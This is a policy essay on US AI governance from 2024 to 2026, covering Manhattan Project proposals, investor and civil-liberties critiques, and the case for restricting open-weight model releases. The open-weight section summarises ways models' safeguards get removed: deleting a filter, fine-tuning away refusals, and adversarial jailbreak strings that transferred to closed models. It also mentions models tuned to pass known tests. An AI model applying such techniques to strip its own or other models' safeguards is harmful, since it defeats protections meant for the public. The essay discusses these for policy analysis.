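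He thought the government's relationship with the laboratories might resemble the Defense Department's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture that included the large cloud companies. He did not expect the government to turn researchers into soldiers or civil servants. The laboratories would "voluntarily" agree to merge (the quotation marks are his), a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. Companies could sell civilian versions later, as Boeing used its experience with military bombers to develop the 707 airliner.

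Aschenbrenner thought regulation would be too slow when the facts might change every week. Officials would have to decide, for instance, whether to delay a training run after an unclear safety test while intelligence reports suggested that China had stolen the previous model. He was not confident that a government project would handle such decisions competently, but he thought startups under commercial pressure would do worse.

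### The Commission's recommendation

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, gave similar advice in its annual report on 19 November 2024. In the first of its 32 recommendations, the Commission asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" aimed at acquiring AGI, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. The Commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people across all cognitive domains and can outdo the sharpest human minds at every task.

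The Commission asked Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts and to fund leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give the project national priority. Despite the name, this was closer to a large purchasing programme than to the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. The Commission did not say how the government should invest the money.

The report's evidence was thin. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the report's judgement that the US and China were "neck and neck", with the leader depending on the technology. That judgement covers a range of emerging technologies, and a close contest in batteries, for example, would not show that China was racing to build AGI. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the head of the software company Palantir, argued from history that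 countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change have often shifted the balance of power. This is a reason to care about AI in general, but it does not establish that AGI is near or that a crash programme is the way to build it. Even Aschenbrenner thought that China's leaders had probably not yet grasped the importance of AGI.

### Federal oversight without a federal project

In April 2024 four senators had already proposed something milder. The Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, the Democrat Jack Reed and the independent Angus King sent a framework to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group. The release, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, describes federal oversight of the hardware used for frontier models, their development and their deployment. The senators limited the framework to biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear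 threats, and offered several options for which body should provide the oversight.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, welcomed the framework but thought it too narrow. In its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), MIRI asked the senators to extend the framework to systems that escape human control, as well as people who misuse them. MIRI argued that a well-meaning company could cause a catastrophe with a system it did not understand, and that rules about terrorists and hostile states would not prevent this.

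On 19 December the four senators and Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, introduced the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. According to AGORA's summary, the bill would have required developers to follow standards for red-teaming and cybersecurity and barred them from deploying models that posed unacceptable risks. The government would therefore have gained the power to stop a release, which AISI lacked, without owning a laboratory or directing its research. The bill died when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025, and Romney retired from the Senate the same day.

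### Where the Manhattan Project comparison breaks down

The United States government paid for the atomic bomb because it had no commercial market, whereas companies expect to earn money from each new AI model. In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, Aschenbrenner calculates that the Manhattan and Apollo programmes each cost about 0.4 per cent of GDP in their peak years, or roughly $100 billion a year today. He expected worldwide investment in AI to exceed $1 trillion a year by 2027, mostly from companies seeking a profit. On his figures, then, AI development did not need a Manhattan Project to fund it. He thought electricity would be the tightest constraint, which the government could ease by approving power stations faster.

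*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts Aschenbrenner's premises about spending, capability and military importance, but denies that they lead to a state takeover. The armed forces already depend on privately made aircraft, software and satellites. Aschenbrenner could reply that he always had in mind an arrangement like the government's with Boeing, and that his main reasons were security and command. That answers the objection about money fairly well. The Commission's position is weaker, because it was asking Congress to fund companies that could already raise vast sums from investors.

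Other critics feared how rival countries would respond. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, opposed an AI Manhattan Project in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). As Outlook Business reports, they argued that the plan assumes rivals will accept permanent inferiority or the risk of annihilation instead of acting to prevent either. China might sabotage American data centres or start its own crash programme. Unlike the secret town of Los Alamos, a computing cluster that uses as much electricity as a small state would be hard to hide.

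Aschenbrenner had considered the risk of sabotage and wanted the government to protect the data centres. He also proposed sharing the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with countries that agreed not to build their own, much as the nuclear powers had offered civilian technology in exchange for promises not to make bombs. His main reply was that China would join the race anyway once it saw what AI could do. But if he was right that China's leaders had not yet grasped this in 2024, the United States could have made them realise it sooner by openly declaring a race.

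Secrecy might also make the systems less safe. Independent researchers find faults in models by using them and publish what they find, and employees can warn the public when managers ignore a problem. Few of them could do so inside a classified programme. Aschenbrenner could reply that the leading laboratories had already stopped publishing their best methods. The Manhattan Project was also kept secret from most members of Congress, and from Harry Truman while he was vice-president. Aschenbrenner wanted to avoid repeating that mistake, and suggested that the Senate confirm the project's senior officials. This would help with accountability, but senators would still learn about the technical dangers mainly from the people running the programme.

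Despite the Manhattan Project's secrecy, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union details of the bomb, and Soviet scientists tested a close copy in 1949. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) concludes that protecting AI weights from foreign adversaries would require unprecedented security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines what a national project would have to defend, including its chips, software, power supply and staff. Many of these weak points would remain if the government took charge, because the project would still buy its equipment from a worldwide industry.

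### What happened after 2024

Congress did not fund the Commission's programme. Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) describes a broad desire in both parties to outcompete China and little interest in regulating AI. Trump revived the comparison with the Manhattan Project on 24 November 2025, when he signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission and likened the two in urgency and ambition. He told the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers and the government's scientific data in one platform, where researchers could train scientific models and use AI agents to test hypotheses. The mission is meant to speed up research in fields such as fusion and biotechnology. Trump did not merge the frontier laboratories or take control of them.

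In a personal blog post, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) graded the forecasts as of 21 May 2026. He judged that most of the technology and infrastructure forecasts he examined had come true, gained support or stayed on course, but that most of the political ones had not. The laboratories had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, the democracies had not formed a coalition, and the government had loosened export controls. Dubach calls the political verdict provisional because some deadlines fall in 2027 or later.

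In June 2024 the best model scored about 60 per cent on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, against about 80 per cent for specialists with PhDs. Aschenbrenner expected models to catch up within a generation or two. That September OpenAI reported that its o1 model had outscored such specialists on a selected set of the questions. Aschenbrenner also forecast that models would be able to do an AI researcher's work by the end of 2027. By late 2026 they were doing part of that work.

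The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* compares the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners promised to invest in their Stargate data centres over four years with Aschenbrenner's figure of $1 trillion of investment a year. The gap is large partly because Stargate is one project, while his figure covered the whole world.

The forecast that key secrets would leak to China by June 2026 is much harder to check, because spies keep their successes secret and companies may never notice a theft. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, four months after OpenAI released the first version of o1. Aschenbrenner had expected American laboratories to be years ahead if they kept such methods secret. DeepSeek's speed could mean that secrets leaked, or that capable engineers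 can work out the methods themselves, in which case locking down the laboratories would have delayed rivals much less than he hoped.

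## The case against closer federal involvement

Some critics thought the government was already too close to the laboratories, rather than too distant, as Aschenbrenner thought. Technology investors and many Republicans feared that the government would end up controlling a young industry. Civil-liberties groups worried more about the military and intelligence agencies, which planned to use the industry's models largely in secret.

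### Why investors opposed testing and reporting

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) led the opposition from investors. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, its founders called bad government policy the greatest threat to technology startups (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024).

Fortune (2023) quotes Marc Andreessen's claim that big companies want a "government-protected cartel", in which nobody can enter the AI business without employing lawyers, policy staff and former officials. Filling in a government form costs a startup about as much as it costs Google, but the startup may have to give up an engineer to pay for it.

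Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, said on The Ezra Klein Show (*The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, 2025) that the laboratories had not known they would have to share their safety results, and that not all of them were pleased. If he is right, the laboratories did not design the requirement to protect themselves, but it could still have had that effect.

In *Trump Vs. Biden*, a podcast released on 16 July 2024, Ben Horowitz objected to regulating dangers that had not yet appeared. He compared it to outlawing cars because somebody might one day build one that nobody could control at 500 miles an hour. The comparison was exaggerated, since Biden's order had outlawed nothing, but the fear behind it is reasonable. Klein raised the example of nuclear power, where a few accidents, most of them with low death tolls, led to rules that the industry's supporters believe crippled it. The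 same example can also support early safety work, because on Klein's account the accidents frightened people into demanding the rules.

Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, made a similar case in Congress. He wanted the federal government to leave AI largely unregulated, as the Clinton administration had left the early internet while that industry grew.

The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, which it called "dangerous", and to support AI development "rooted in free speech and human flourishing". Marc Andreessen read the promise aloud on a podcast with Ben Horowitz, in a passage quoted in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, and said the two had confirmed it with Trump over dinner. They endorsed Trump in the same episode, giving taxes, AI and cryptocurrency as their main reasons,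 according to Fortune (2024). Trump repealed the order on his first day in office.

The two investors' interests extended beyond small companies. Their firm had backed xAI and the French developer Mistral (TechCrunch, 2024), and Andreessen sat on Meta's board, so he had a stake in two of the five leading American laboratories.

### The burden on small developers in 2024

The compulsory reports cost small developers almost nothing, because almost none of them had to file one. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip in 2024, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in a large training run. At that rate, a run that reached the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations would need about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost around $140 million at a rental price of two dollars an hour. Even at $200 an hour, the 333 hours of paperwork a year implied by BIS's estimate would cost less than $70,000,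 or about a twentieth of one per cent of the cost of the run. Buchanan's figure was much lower. He said some chief executives had estimated that sharing their test results took one day of an employee's work. That covered only part of what BIS wanted, but either amount of work is trivial for a company that can afford the training.

Investors deciding in 2024 whether to fund a company for ten years had better grounds for concern about the later years. If the price of computation halved every two years, the same run would cost about $35 million in 2028, which a well-funded startup could afford. Commerce could also lower the threshold, since Biden had told it to keep the technical conditions up to date.

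Most AI startups don't train frontier models. They build products on other companies' models, and an open-weight model lets them do so without depending on a larger competitor. Microsoft's *AI for startups* (2024), a joint statement with a16z, credits open-source models with reducing the imbalance of power between major institutions and small newcomers. Limits on publishing weights would therefore have hurt many more startups than a survey of the largest laboratories would have. The administration considered such limits in 2024 but did not impose them.

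### Andreessen's account of his White House meetings

After the election Andreessen accused the administration of planning to restrict AI to two or three large companies under direct government control. He said he and Horowitz had learned of the plan when they met senior White House staff in May 2024. On Joe Rogan's podcast that November, as transcribed by Inside Analysis, he recalled officials telling him not to bother with startups because "there's no way we're going to permit that to happen". In December he told the journalist Bari Weiss that officials had advised his firm against funding AI startups.

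Buchanan confirmed that he had met Andreessen once but did not know whether that was the meeting in question. Klein asked whether Andreessen's description matched the conversation. Buchanan replied that Andreessen had raised concerns about startups and competition. He then cited the administration's record, including a long section on competition in Biden's order and instructions to agencies to buy AI from a wide range of vendors. He did not directly deny that anyone had used the words Andreessen reported.

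Sam Altman, whose company would presumably have been among those favoured, said he had never heard of such a plan in his own meetings with officials, according to TechCrunch's *Sam Altman disputes Marc Andreessen’s description of AI meetings with Biden administration*. This is limited evidence against Andreessen's account, because an official who discussed such a plan with an investor might not have mentioned it to OpenAI. MRC Free Speech America (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, called Andreessen's account true in March 2026 and complained that the officials responsible had since gone to work for Anthropic. Sacks was not in the Biden administration and offered no record of the meeting.

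The public evidence confirms that the two investors met administration officials. Horowitz said in July 2024 that they had met Jeff Zients, the chief of staff, as well as Jake Sullivan and Gina Raimondo. But Andreessen did not say which official had described the plan, and TechCrunch noted that nobody knew how the others in the room would recall the conversation. No notes or recording have become public. The administration also did not act as if it had such a plan. In January 2024, White House staff and antitrust officials held a listening session on competition in AI, according to a White House readout (2024).

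Horowitz's description in July, as Techdirt quotes it, was milder than Andreessen's later versions. He complained that White House officials thought they knew that startups would not matter and that only a few companies would be able to build big models. That is a forecast about the cost of computing. Buchanan made the same forecast on Klein's programme, but insisted that the administration had tried to counteract the trend. An official may well have added that the government would watch those few companies closely, and an investor in startups could have heard this as a plan to eliminate startups. This explanation fits the evidence better than a secret policy does, but an official could still have said what Andreessen remembers.

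Horowitz also saw distillation as a reason to doubt the forecast. This technique trains one model on the outputs of another, which lets a small company copy some of a large model's abilities cheaply. He complained that officials had apparently never heard of it.

### The legal objection to the Defense Production Act

Opponents of the reporting requirement also argued that Biden had no authority to impose it. He relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in September 1950, during the Korean War, so that the President could direct steel, machinery and other supplies to the armed forces. AI models were not in short supply, and the government was not trying to increase their production. In the critics' view, Biden was using a law about wartime production to regulate a consumer technology because Congress had not passed one about AI.

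The government had a fairly good answer. Congress has amended the Act many times, and its definition of national defence now includes homeland security and protecting critical infrastructure. Presidents have used the Act in peacetime, and Biden invoked it in 2022 to relieve a shortage of baby formula. BIS had long used the Act's power to demand information for its studies of other industries. Asking a company where its computing clusters are and how it guards them is well within that power.

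The government would have had more trouble defending the permanent schedule of quarterly notices and the demand for test results on biological weapons, which look more like supervision than a study. A judge might also have been less willing than in earlier years to accept the government's reading of the statute, because in June 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies when a statute is ambiguous.

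No court ruled on the objection. No company is publicly known to have challenged the survey that BIS sent out in January 2024, and Trump revoked Biden's order before BIS had issued a final rule. The few companies that received the survey were also seeking government contracts and good relations with the testers, so they had little reason to sue over paperwork. A future president who used the Defense Production Act in the same way could face the objection again.

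### Voluntary requests as a licence

Investors and their allies also doubted that a company could freely refuse a government request. A laboratory needs permits for its data centres, visas for its engineers and, increasingly, federal customers. If officials ask to test a model before its release, the company may agree because it fears retaliation in these other areas. The government would then have the power of a licensing authority without a law to limit its discretion or a court to review its decisions.

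There was little sign in 2024 that the government was coercing AI laboratories. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI stayed out of the August agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, and the government did not visibly punish them. Ben Buchanan, who had been the White House's special adviser on AI, later said that the institute had a memorandum with xAI too. Meta released Llama 3.1 without government permission.

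In 2026 the warning looked much more credible. Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI policy, argued in an article quoted by Techdirt that Trump's supposedly voluntary testing programme was really a licensing system. The administration had made Anthropic withdraw public access to its Fable model and asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Ball's main complaint was that nobody, including the officials, knew what a company had to do to get approval. He expected officials to keep refusing approval until somebody wrote a standard.

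That prediction was too pessimistic. Smillie reports in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* (2026) that OpenAI went ahead with a release in July after altering its plans in discussions with the administration. Altman did not disclose what had changed. According to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), he called the later review of OpenAI's Astra model "productive", although a chief executive who needs the government's goodwill would find it hard to criticise the review. Such private negotiations favour companies whose leaders can get a meeting with the commerce secretary. A small developer would probably be better off with a published standard, even a compulsory one, because it could find out what was required.

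### The civil-liberties objection to NSM-25

Civil-liberties groups worried about how the government would use the models. Intelligence agencies already collect far more satellite images, messages and other data than their staff can examine. Klein pointed out that this shortage of analysts makes extra data less valuable, so powerful AI that could examine it would increase the incentive to spy. Buchanan agreed, and said the country needed legal protections that would hold even as that incentive grew. Klein also cited the economist Samuel Hammond's observation that many laws would be intolerable if the state could enforce them perfectly. Legislators wrote those laws assuming that police time would be scarce.

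A framework published with NSM-25 banned some uses of AI, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, and required agencies to take precautions with other "high-impact" uses. But the memorandum had a classified annex, which according to the public text dealt with sensitive matters such as countering adversaries' use of AI. Outsiders could not tell whether the annex weakened any of the public promises.

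The American Civil Liberties Union objected that national security agencies should not police themselves. Under the memorandum, each agency head was to assess and reduce the risks of that agency's own AI. Miller and Lennett (2024) note in *White House AI Memo Promises to Balance National Security Interests with Privacy* that AISI's responsibilities did not extend to evaluating systems that the government might use for national security. AISI could examine whether a chatbot would help a terrorist, but an agency that wanted a surveillance system would itself judge whether the system was safe and fair. AISI would also have struggled to take on this work because, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it lacked significant funding and staff for the tasks it already had.

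An agency's chief AI officer could also grant a written waiver of the required precautions, for instance if they would seriously impede critical operations. Some flexibility is sensible, because an agency tracking an imminent attack can't always wait for a full risk assessment. But the official who granted the waiver worked for the agency that wanted it, and an agency under pressure is likely to regard many of its operations as critical.

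Outsiders could check very little of the government's use of AI for national security. Civilian agencies published a list of more than 1,700 uses of AI in December 2024, but the intelligence agencies did not have to contribute, and the Defense Department did not have to list its uses individually. Agencies had to compile an inventory of their high-impact national security uses for the White House, not for the public.

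In his defence, Buchanan pointed to the US system of intelligence oversight, which he admitted was flawed. Congressional committees and inspectors general can read classified files, so the agencies were not left entirely to judge their own conduct. But secret oversight had failed before. For years the NSA collected Americans' phone records in bulk with the approval of a secret court. The public learned of it from Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that Congress had never authorised the programme. Oversight has also weakened since Biden left office. In January 2025 Trump removed the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent watchdog for counterterrorism programmes, leaving it without a quorum.

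Biden's limits could not bind his successor either. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) complains that Trump's replacement for NSM-25 contains no comparable framework. It also objects that the new memorandum refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although constitutional protections also cover noncitizens in the country. The civil-liberties groups were right about the central weakness of NSM-25, which was that people outside the government could neither verify the safeguards nor keep them in place. It is unknown whether agencies abused AI under NSM-25, because so little about their use of it became public.

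### Where the critics disagree

Investors such as Andreessen generally trust companies more than the state. They believe competition will discipline a bad company, whereas a bad rule may last for decades. They have no general objection to working with the armed forces, and a16z has invested in the weapons maker Anduril. Civil-liberties groups distrust partnerships between companies and agencies, because a company can give an agency new surveillance powers in return for contracts, without the people under surveillance having any say.

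Investors and civil-liberties groups would have changed the 2024 policies in opposite directions. Investors wanted to abolish the compulsory reports. A civil-liberties group could accept the reports but would want the public to see more of them and Congress to replace the President's promises with law. But both had reason to object when the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal amid backlash* (2026) reports that Anthropic had sought guarantees against the use of its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. In *Trump’s Two-Faced AI Policy*, Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank that favours light regulation, accused the administration of abusing procurement to crush an American company. For civil-liberties groups, the problem began before the blacklisting, when the public's protection from mass surveillance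 came to depend on what a company could negotiate with the Pentagon.

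## The case for restricting the most capable open-weight releases

In 2024 some researchers and security specialists concluded that the government should be able to stop developers from publishing the weights of the most dangerous models, even if it left other open releases alone. They reasoned that nobody can recall weights once they are published.

### Why publication is different

Supporters of restrictions compare two mistakes. If officials hold back a harmless model for a year, businesses and researchers lose a year's use of it, but the developer can still publish it afterwards. If a developer publishes a model that turns out to help people make biological weapons, anyone who has downloaded it can use and copy it indefinitely. Supporters argue that it is worth holding back harmless models fairly often to avoid a release that could kill thousands of people.

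The case for restriction depends partly on releases being irreversible, but the same is true of publishing a chemistry textbook. The case therefore also requires reasons to think that a published model is more dangerous than the same model on a company's servers.

One reason to restrict these releases is that users can remove the developer's safeguards. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a 2023 paper by Elizabeth Seger and more than twenty co-authors, sets out the scholarly version of the case and explains that some safeguards are much weaker than others. The image generator Stable Diffusion had a safety filter that checked the finished picture separately, and a user could disable it by deleting one line of code. Training away a language model's refusals takes more skill, roughly that of someone who has passed a graduate machine learning course. Teaching a model a dangerous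 ability it lacks is harder still, because the user also needs suitable training data. By 2026 most people who wanted a model without refusals could simply download one. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* counts more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, under a search term for models altered in this way.

Seger and her co-authors also cite an attack in which researchers used the weights of two open models to calculate strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests. The technique also worked on the closed models GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard, whose weights the researchers had never seen.

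Publishing a model's weights also prevents the developer from catching misuse. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft closed accounts that they linked to hackers working for China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. OpenAI cited the case in its comment to NTIA that spring, noting that the hackers could have run the models on their own machines if it had published the weights. OpenAI did not ask for a ban, but its example supports restriction. Anthropic gave another example in 2026, when it disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. It banned the accounts, reported them and strengthened its safeguards.

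The remaining reason for restriction is that rival states get American open models for free. NTIA's *Policy Approaches*, the part of its 2024 report that weighs the options, accepts that restricting certain advanced models could stop "countries of concern" from building on them to gain an advantage in research. This argument depends on the United States being ahead, because a country with equally good models of its own gains little from a free copy. *Policy Approaches* also accepts that restricting models trained on biological data might make biological weapons harder to obtain.

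### Which models the argument covers

Seger and her co-authors thought that open release had done much more good than harm up to 2023. They argued that some models likely to appear soon would be too dangerous to publish, "at least initially", but did not claim this of any existing model. They thought developers might safely publish the same models later, once society had better defences. They were worried about extreme harm, which earlier researchers had put at tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

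They also explained why the good record of open-source software might not carry over to open-weight models. When volunteers find a bug in a program, they can usually fix it, and honest users install the fix. A flaw in a language model takes expensive research to understand and may have no clean fix. Even if there is one, someone who wants to exploit the flaw will keep the old version.

The paper avoids the word "frontier" for the models it warns about, because a model that can help build a weapon is just as dangerous two years later, when better models exist. A dangerous model also doesn't have to be general-purpose. Researchers had already shown that people could repurpose narrow drug-discovery software to design chemical weapons. A law aimed only at the largest language models would miss both older models and specialized ones that are dangerous.

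### The Gladstone AI plan

The most detailed proposal for a restriction came from Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs officials on AI. Two of its founders, the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, had been warning the government about AI since 2021. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, many officials agreed with the brothers about the risks but said another department was responsible for dealing with them. The brothers eventually found a willing office in the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which handles nuclear, chemical and biological threats. The bureau wanted a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors, and in November 2022 the department commissioned one from Gladstone for $250,000.

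The Harrises and a third founder, the former Defense Department official Mark Beall, spent thirteen months on their report and talked to more than 200 people in governments, cloud companies, safety organisations and the laboratories. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), delivered on 26 February 2024, proposed interim safeguards for the first one to three years, followed by a law creating a Frontier AI Systems Administration that could license the development and deployment of models. Congress would also set civil and criminal penalties, and the United States would then seek a treaty extending the system to other countries.

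The plan also says that the authorities should "urgently" consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, with prison as a possible punishment. Edouard Harris told TIME that open source was "overall massively positive for the world" and that the team had spent a long time looking for an alternative. They settled on the recommendation because anyone with the weights could cheaply remove a model's safeguards. He added that a model that seems safe on release may prove dangerous later.

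To set the limits, Harris and colleagues adapted the idea of breakout time from nuclear policy, where it means how long a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb. In their version, it is how long an actor would need to train from scratch a model equal to the best existing one. In their example, the regulator aims for a breakout time of 18 months for a model equal to GPT-4, on worst-case assumptions. Publishing the weights of such a model would cut that time to however long a download takes, so a regulator with this goal could hardly permit it.

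In *On the Gladstone Report* (Mowshowitz, 2024), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the full plan, which divided models into four tiers by the computation used to train them. Meta's three Llama 3.1 models, released in July 2024, show how strict the tiers were. The estimates of training computation for the two smaller models assume six operations per parameter per token and about 15 trillion training tokens.

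| Tier | Training operations | Treatment in the example | Llama 3.1 model in this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 10^23 | free to develop and publish | none |
| 2 | 10^23 to 10^24 | developer must check the model's abilities | 8B (about 7 × 10^23) |
| 3 | 10^24 to 10^25 | licence needed, weights protected | 70B (about 6 × 10^24) |
| 4 | above 10^25 | too risky to develop for now | 405B (3.8 × 10^25) |

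On these figures, Meta could not legally have trained its largest model and would have needed a licence for the middle one. GPT-4, at an estimated 2 × 10^25 operations, would also have been banned. TIME describes the example differently, with the ban starting just above the computation used for GPT-4 and Gemini. One of the plan's authors replied to Mowshowitz that all the numbers were illustrations and that the regulator would choose its own. Mowshowitz answered that people would treat them as proposals anyway. He was right, and anyone who proposes a ban should be able to say roughly where it should begin.

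The State Department did not adopt the plan. The plan's first page carries a disclaimer that its contents do not reflect the views of the department or the US government. The department told The Washington Times (2024) that there were "differing views in the AI community" about the risk, and that it would keep working with other agencies.

### Criticism of Gladstone's evidence

Gladstone asked technical staff at the laboratories how likely AI was to have "global and irreversible effects" in 2024, and reported answers between 4 and 20 per cent. According to *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (Krietzberg, 2024), Edouard Harris later said that the team had asked only "5-10" people. That is too few to support a percentage. Mowshowitz also found the question too vague, since an AI campaign that swung a presidential election might count.

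The interviews had a similar problem, because Gladstone quoted a few alarmed employees without saying how many of the 200 people it consulted agreed with them. A sceptic could reasonably assume these were the most worried people it had met. Mowshowitz, who shared most of Gladstone's fears, thought the plan would not convince anyone who had already considered the arguments and rejected them.

Harris and colleagues admitted that there was no direct evidence for or against the danger that people might lose control of advanced AI, and relied on theory supported by experiments on weaker systems. Critics also questioned Beall's motives because he left Gladstone to start a political fundraising group for AI safety, which he launched the day the plan came out. VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety* quotes William Falcon, who runs an open-source AI company, calling the claim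 that open source could cause extinction "very silly".

The weak survey only slightly weakens the argument about weights, because anyone can check that users remove safeguards and that nobody can recall a published file. It weakens the case for the proposed limits more, because a regulator needs to measure danger before it can justify banning a model as capable as GPT-4, and Gladstone had no such measurement.

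### Staged release and access for researchers

Seger and her co-authors wanted developers to consider several arrangements between a closed service and a public download. One is a staged release, in which the developer widens access gradually and watches how people use the model before deciding on the next step. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way in 2019, publishing the smallest version in February and the full one, about twelve times as large, in November. Meanwhile, outside institutions studied the model's biases and ways to detect its writing.

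GPT-2 also shows the limits of the method. Two researchers from Brown University published their own copy of the full-sized model that August, so for the last three months OpenAI was withholding something people could already get elsewhere. If the early stages run on the developer's servers, the developer also sees what users do while the safeguards are in place but learns much less about what they would do after removing them. The paper therefore recommends letting testers fine-tune a model before its release.

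A developer could also give the weights only to people it has vetted, after checking who they are, who funds them and what they plan to do. It would mark each copy to trace leaks, but a mark only identifies the culprit afterwards. The restricted weights of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked within a week.

Researchers could instead study the model through the developer's servers, with deeper access than customers get. This is much safer, but the company chooses the researchers and may prefer friendly ones. Outsiders may also not know enough about a private model to ask for the access they need. The paper suggests that an independent body, perhaps a government one, should decide who gets access and how much. None of these arrangements would help a startup that wants to build a product without depending on a larger company, so they replace the scientific benefits of open weights better than the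 commercial ones.

### What a legal restriction would have to specify

A law against publishing certain weights needs a criterion that separates forbidden models from permitted ones. Training computation is the simplest, because a developer can calculate it before training begins. But because training keeps getting more efficient, the regulator would have to keep lowering the limit to cover the same abilities, and would catch many more developers each time. Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed halves about every eight months. At that pace, the limit would have to fall tenfold in about 27 months. Gladstone foresaw the problem and suggested that the new agency might block publication of research that makes training more efficient, but conceded that this might hurt American industry and prove unworkable.

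A trigger based on tested ability is closer to the danger. Gladstone's example combined the two by also moving a model into Tier 3 if it scored 70 per cent on MMLU, a general test of academic knowledge. MMLU was a poor choice because it doesn't measure whether a model can help build a weapon. The score also depends on how the tester asks the questions. Meta reported that its smallest Llama 3.1 model scored 69.4, just under the limit, when shown five sample questions first, and 73.0 when given no samples but allowed to reason before answering. According to The Decoder's *Ban on open source AI models*, Gladstone itself warned regulators not to rely on tests, because developers who know the questions can adjust a model to pass. Secret questions and independent examiners would reduce this cheating, but testers can never prove that a dangerous ability is absent.

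The number of users is a poor trigger for restricting open-weight models. It is one of the criteria in the European Union's AI Act for deciding which models need extra oversight, and it makes sense for harms that grow with popularity, such as biased hiring decisions. But an open model's users can be counted only after its weights are published, when a restriction is useless. The count is also a poor guide to the risk of terrorism, because a terrorist group needs only one copy.

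The law must also say whom it binds. A law that covers only the company that trained the model would miss anyone else who publishes a stolen copy or a more dangerous version. If it covers everyone who passes on a copy, police would have to pursue students and hobbyists all over the world. A sensible law would probably concentrate on the original developer and the large hosting websites, and accept that some copies will get through.

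A court can order a negligent developer to pay damages, but only after the harm, and victims may struggle to prove that the model caused it when a criminal acted in between. The damage could also far exceed the developer's wealth, and Mowshowitz mentions compulsory insurance as one answer. Seger and her co-authors conclude that only regulation can enforce a rule before publication, through licences, fines or other penalties, though they warn that established companies might use safety as an excuse to keep out competitors. The prison terms Gladstone proposes would deter executives more than fines, but they would also frighten academics if the offence was vague. Any American ban on publication would face a free-speech challenge.

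Foreign releases are the hardest problem for the case for restriction, and the point on which it has weakened most. Greg Allen of CSIS asked in TIME whether a ban would simply move the open-source community to Europe. Gladstone's answer was a treaty, but Mowshowitz found no reason in the plan for China to sign one that kept it behind. An American law would have covered Meta, which published the strongest open model in 2024, but by 2026 it would have missed Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the American frontier.

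### The position in 2026

NTIA decided in July 2024 that the evidence did not justify restrictions, but it kept open the option of restricting future classes of weights. Supporters of caution have since focused less on bans and more on the conditions for release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness that depend on a rigorous risk assessment, and finds that developers and governments still have no shared standard for deciding when to publish an advanced model. Bengüsu Özcan argues in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that without such standards, each new open-weight model is "another uncontrolled experiment on the public". SmarterX reports that Thinking Machines Lab, the company of former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, has proposed a staged release that starts with a monitored service and moves towards full publication only as the evidence allows.

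In an industry letter of 24 July 2026, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), more than 70 companies urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Anthropic did not sign, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) calls it the most prominent holdout. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a reply published by the company on 27 July that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were "a public good".

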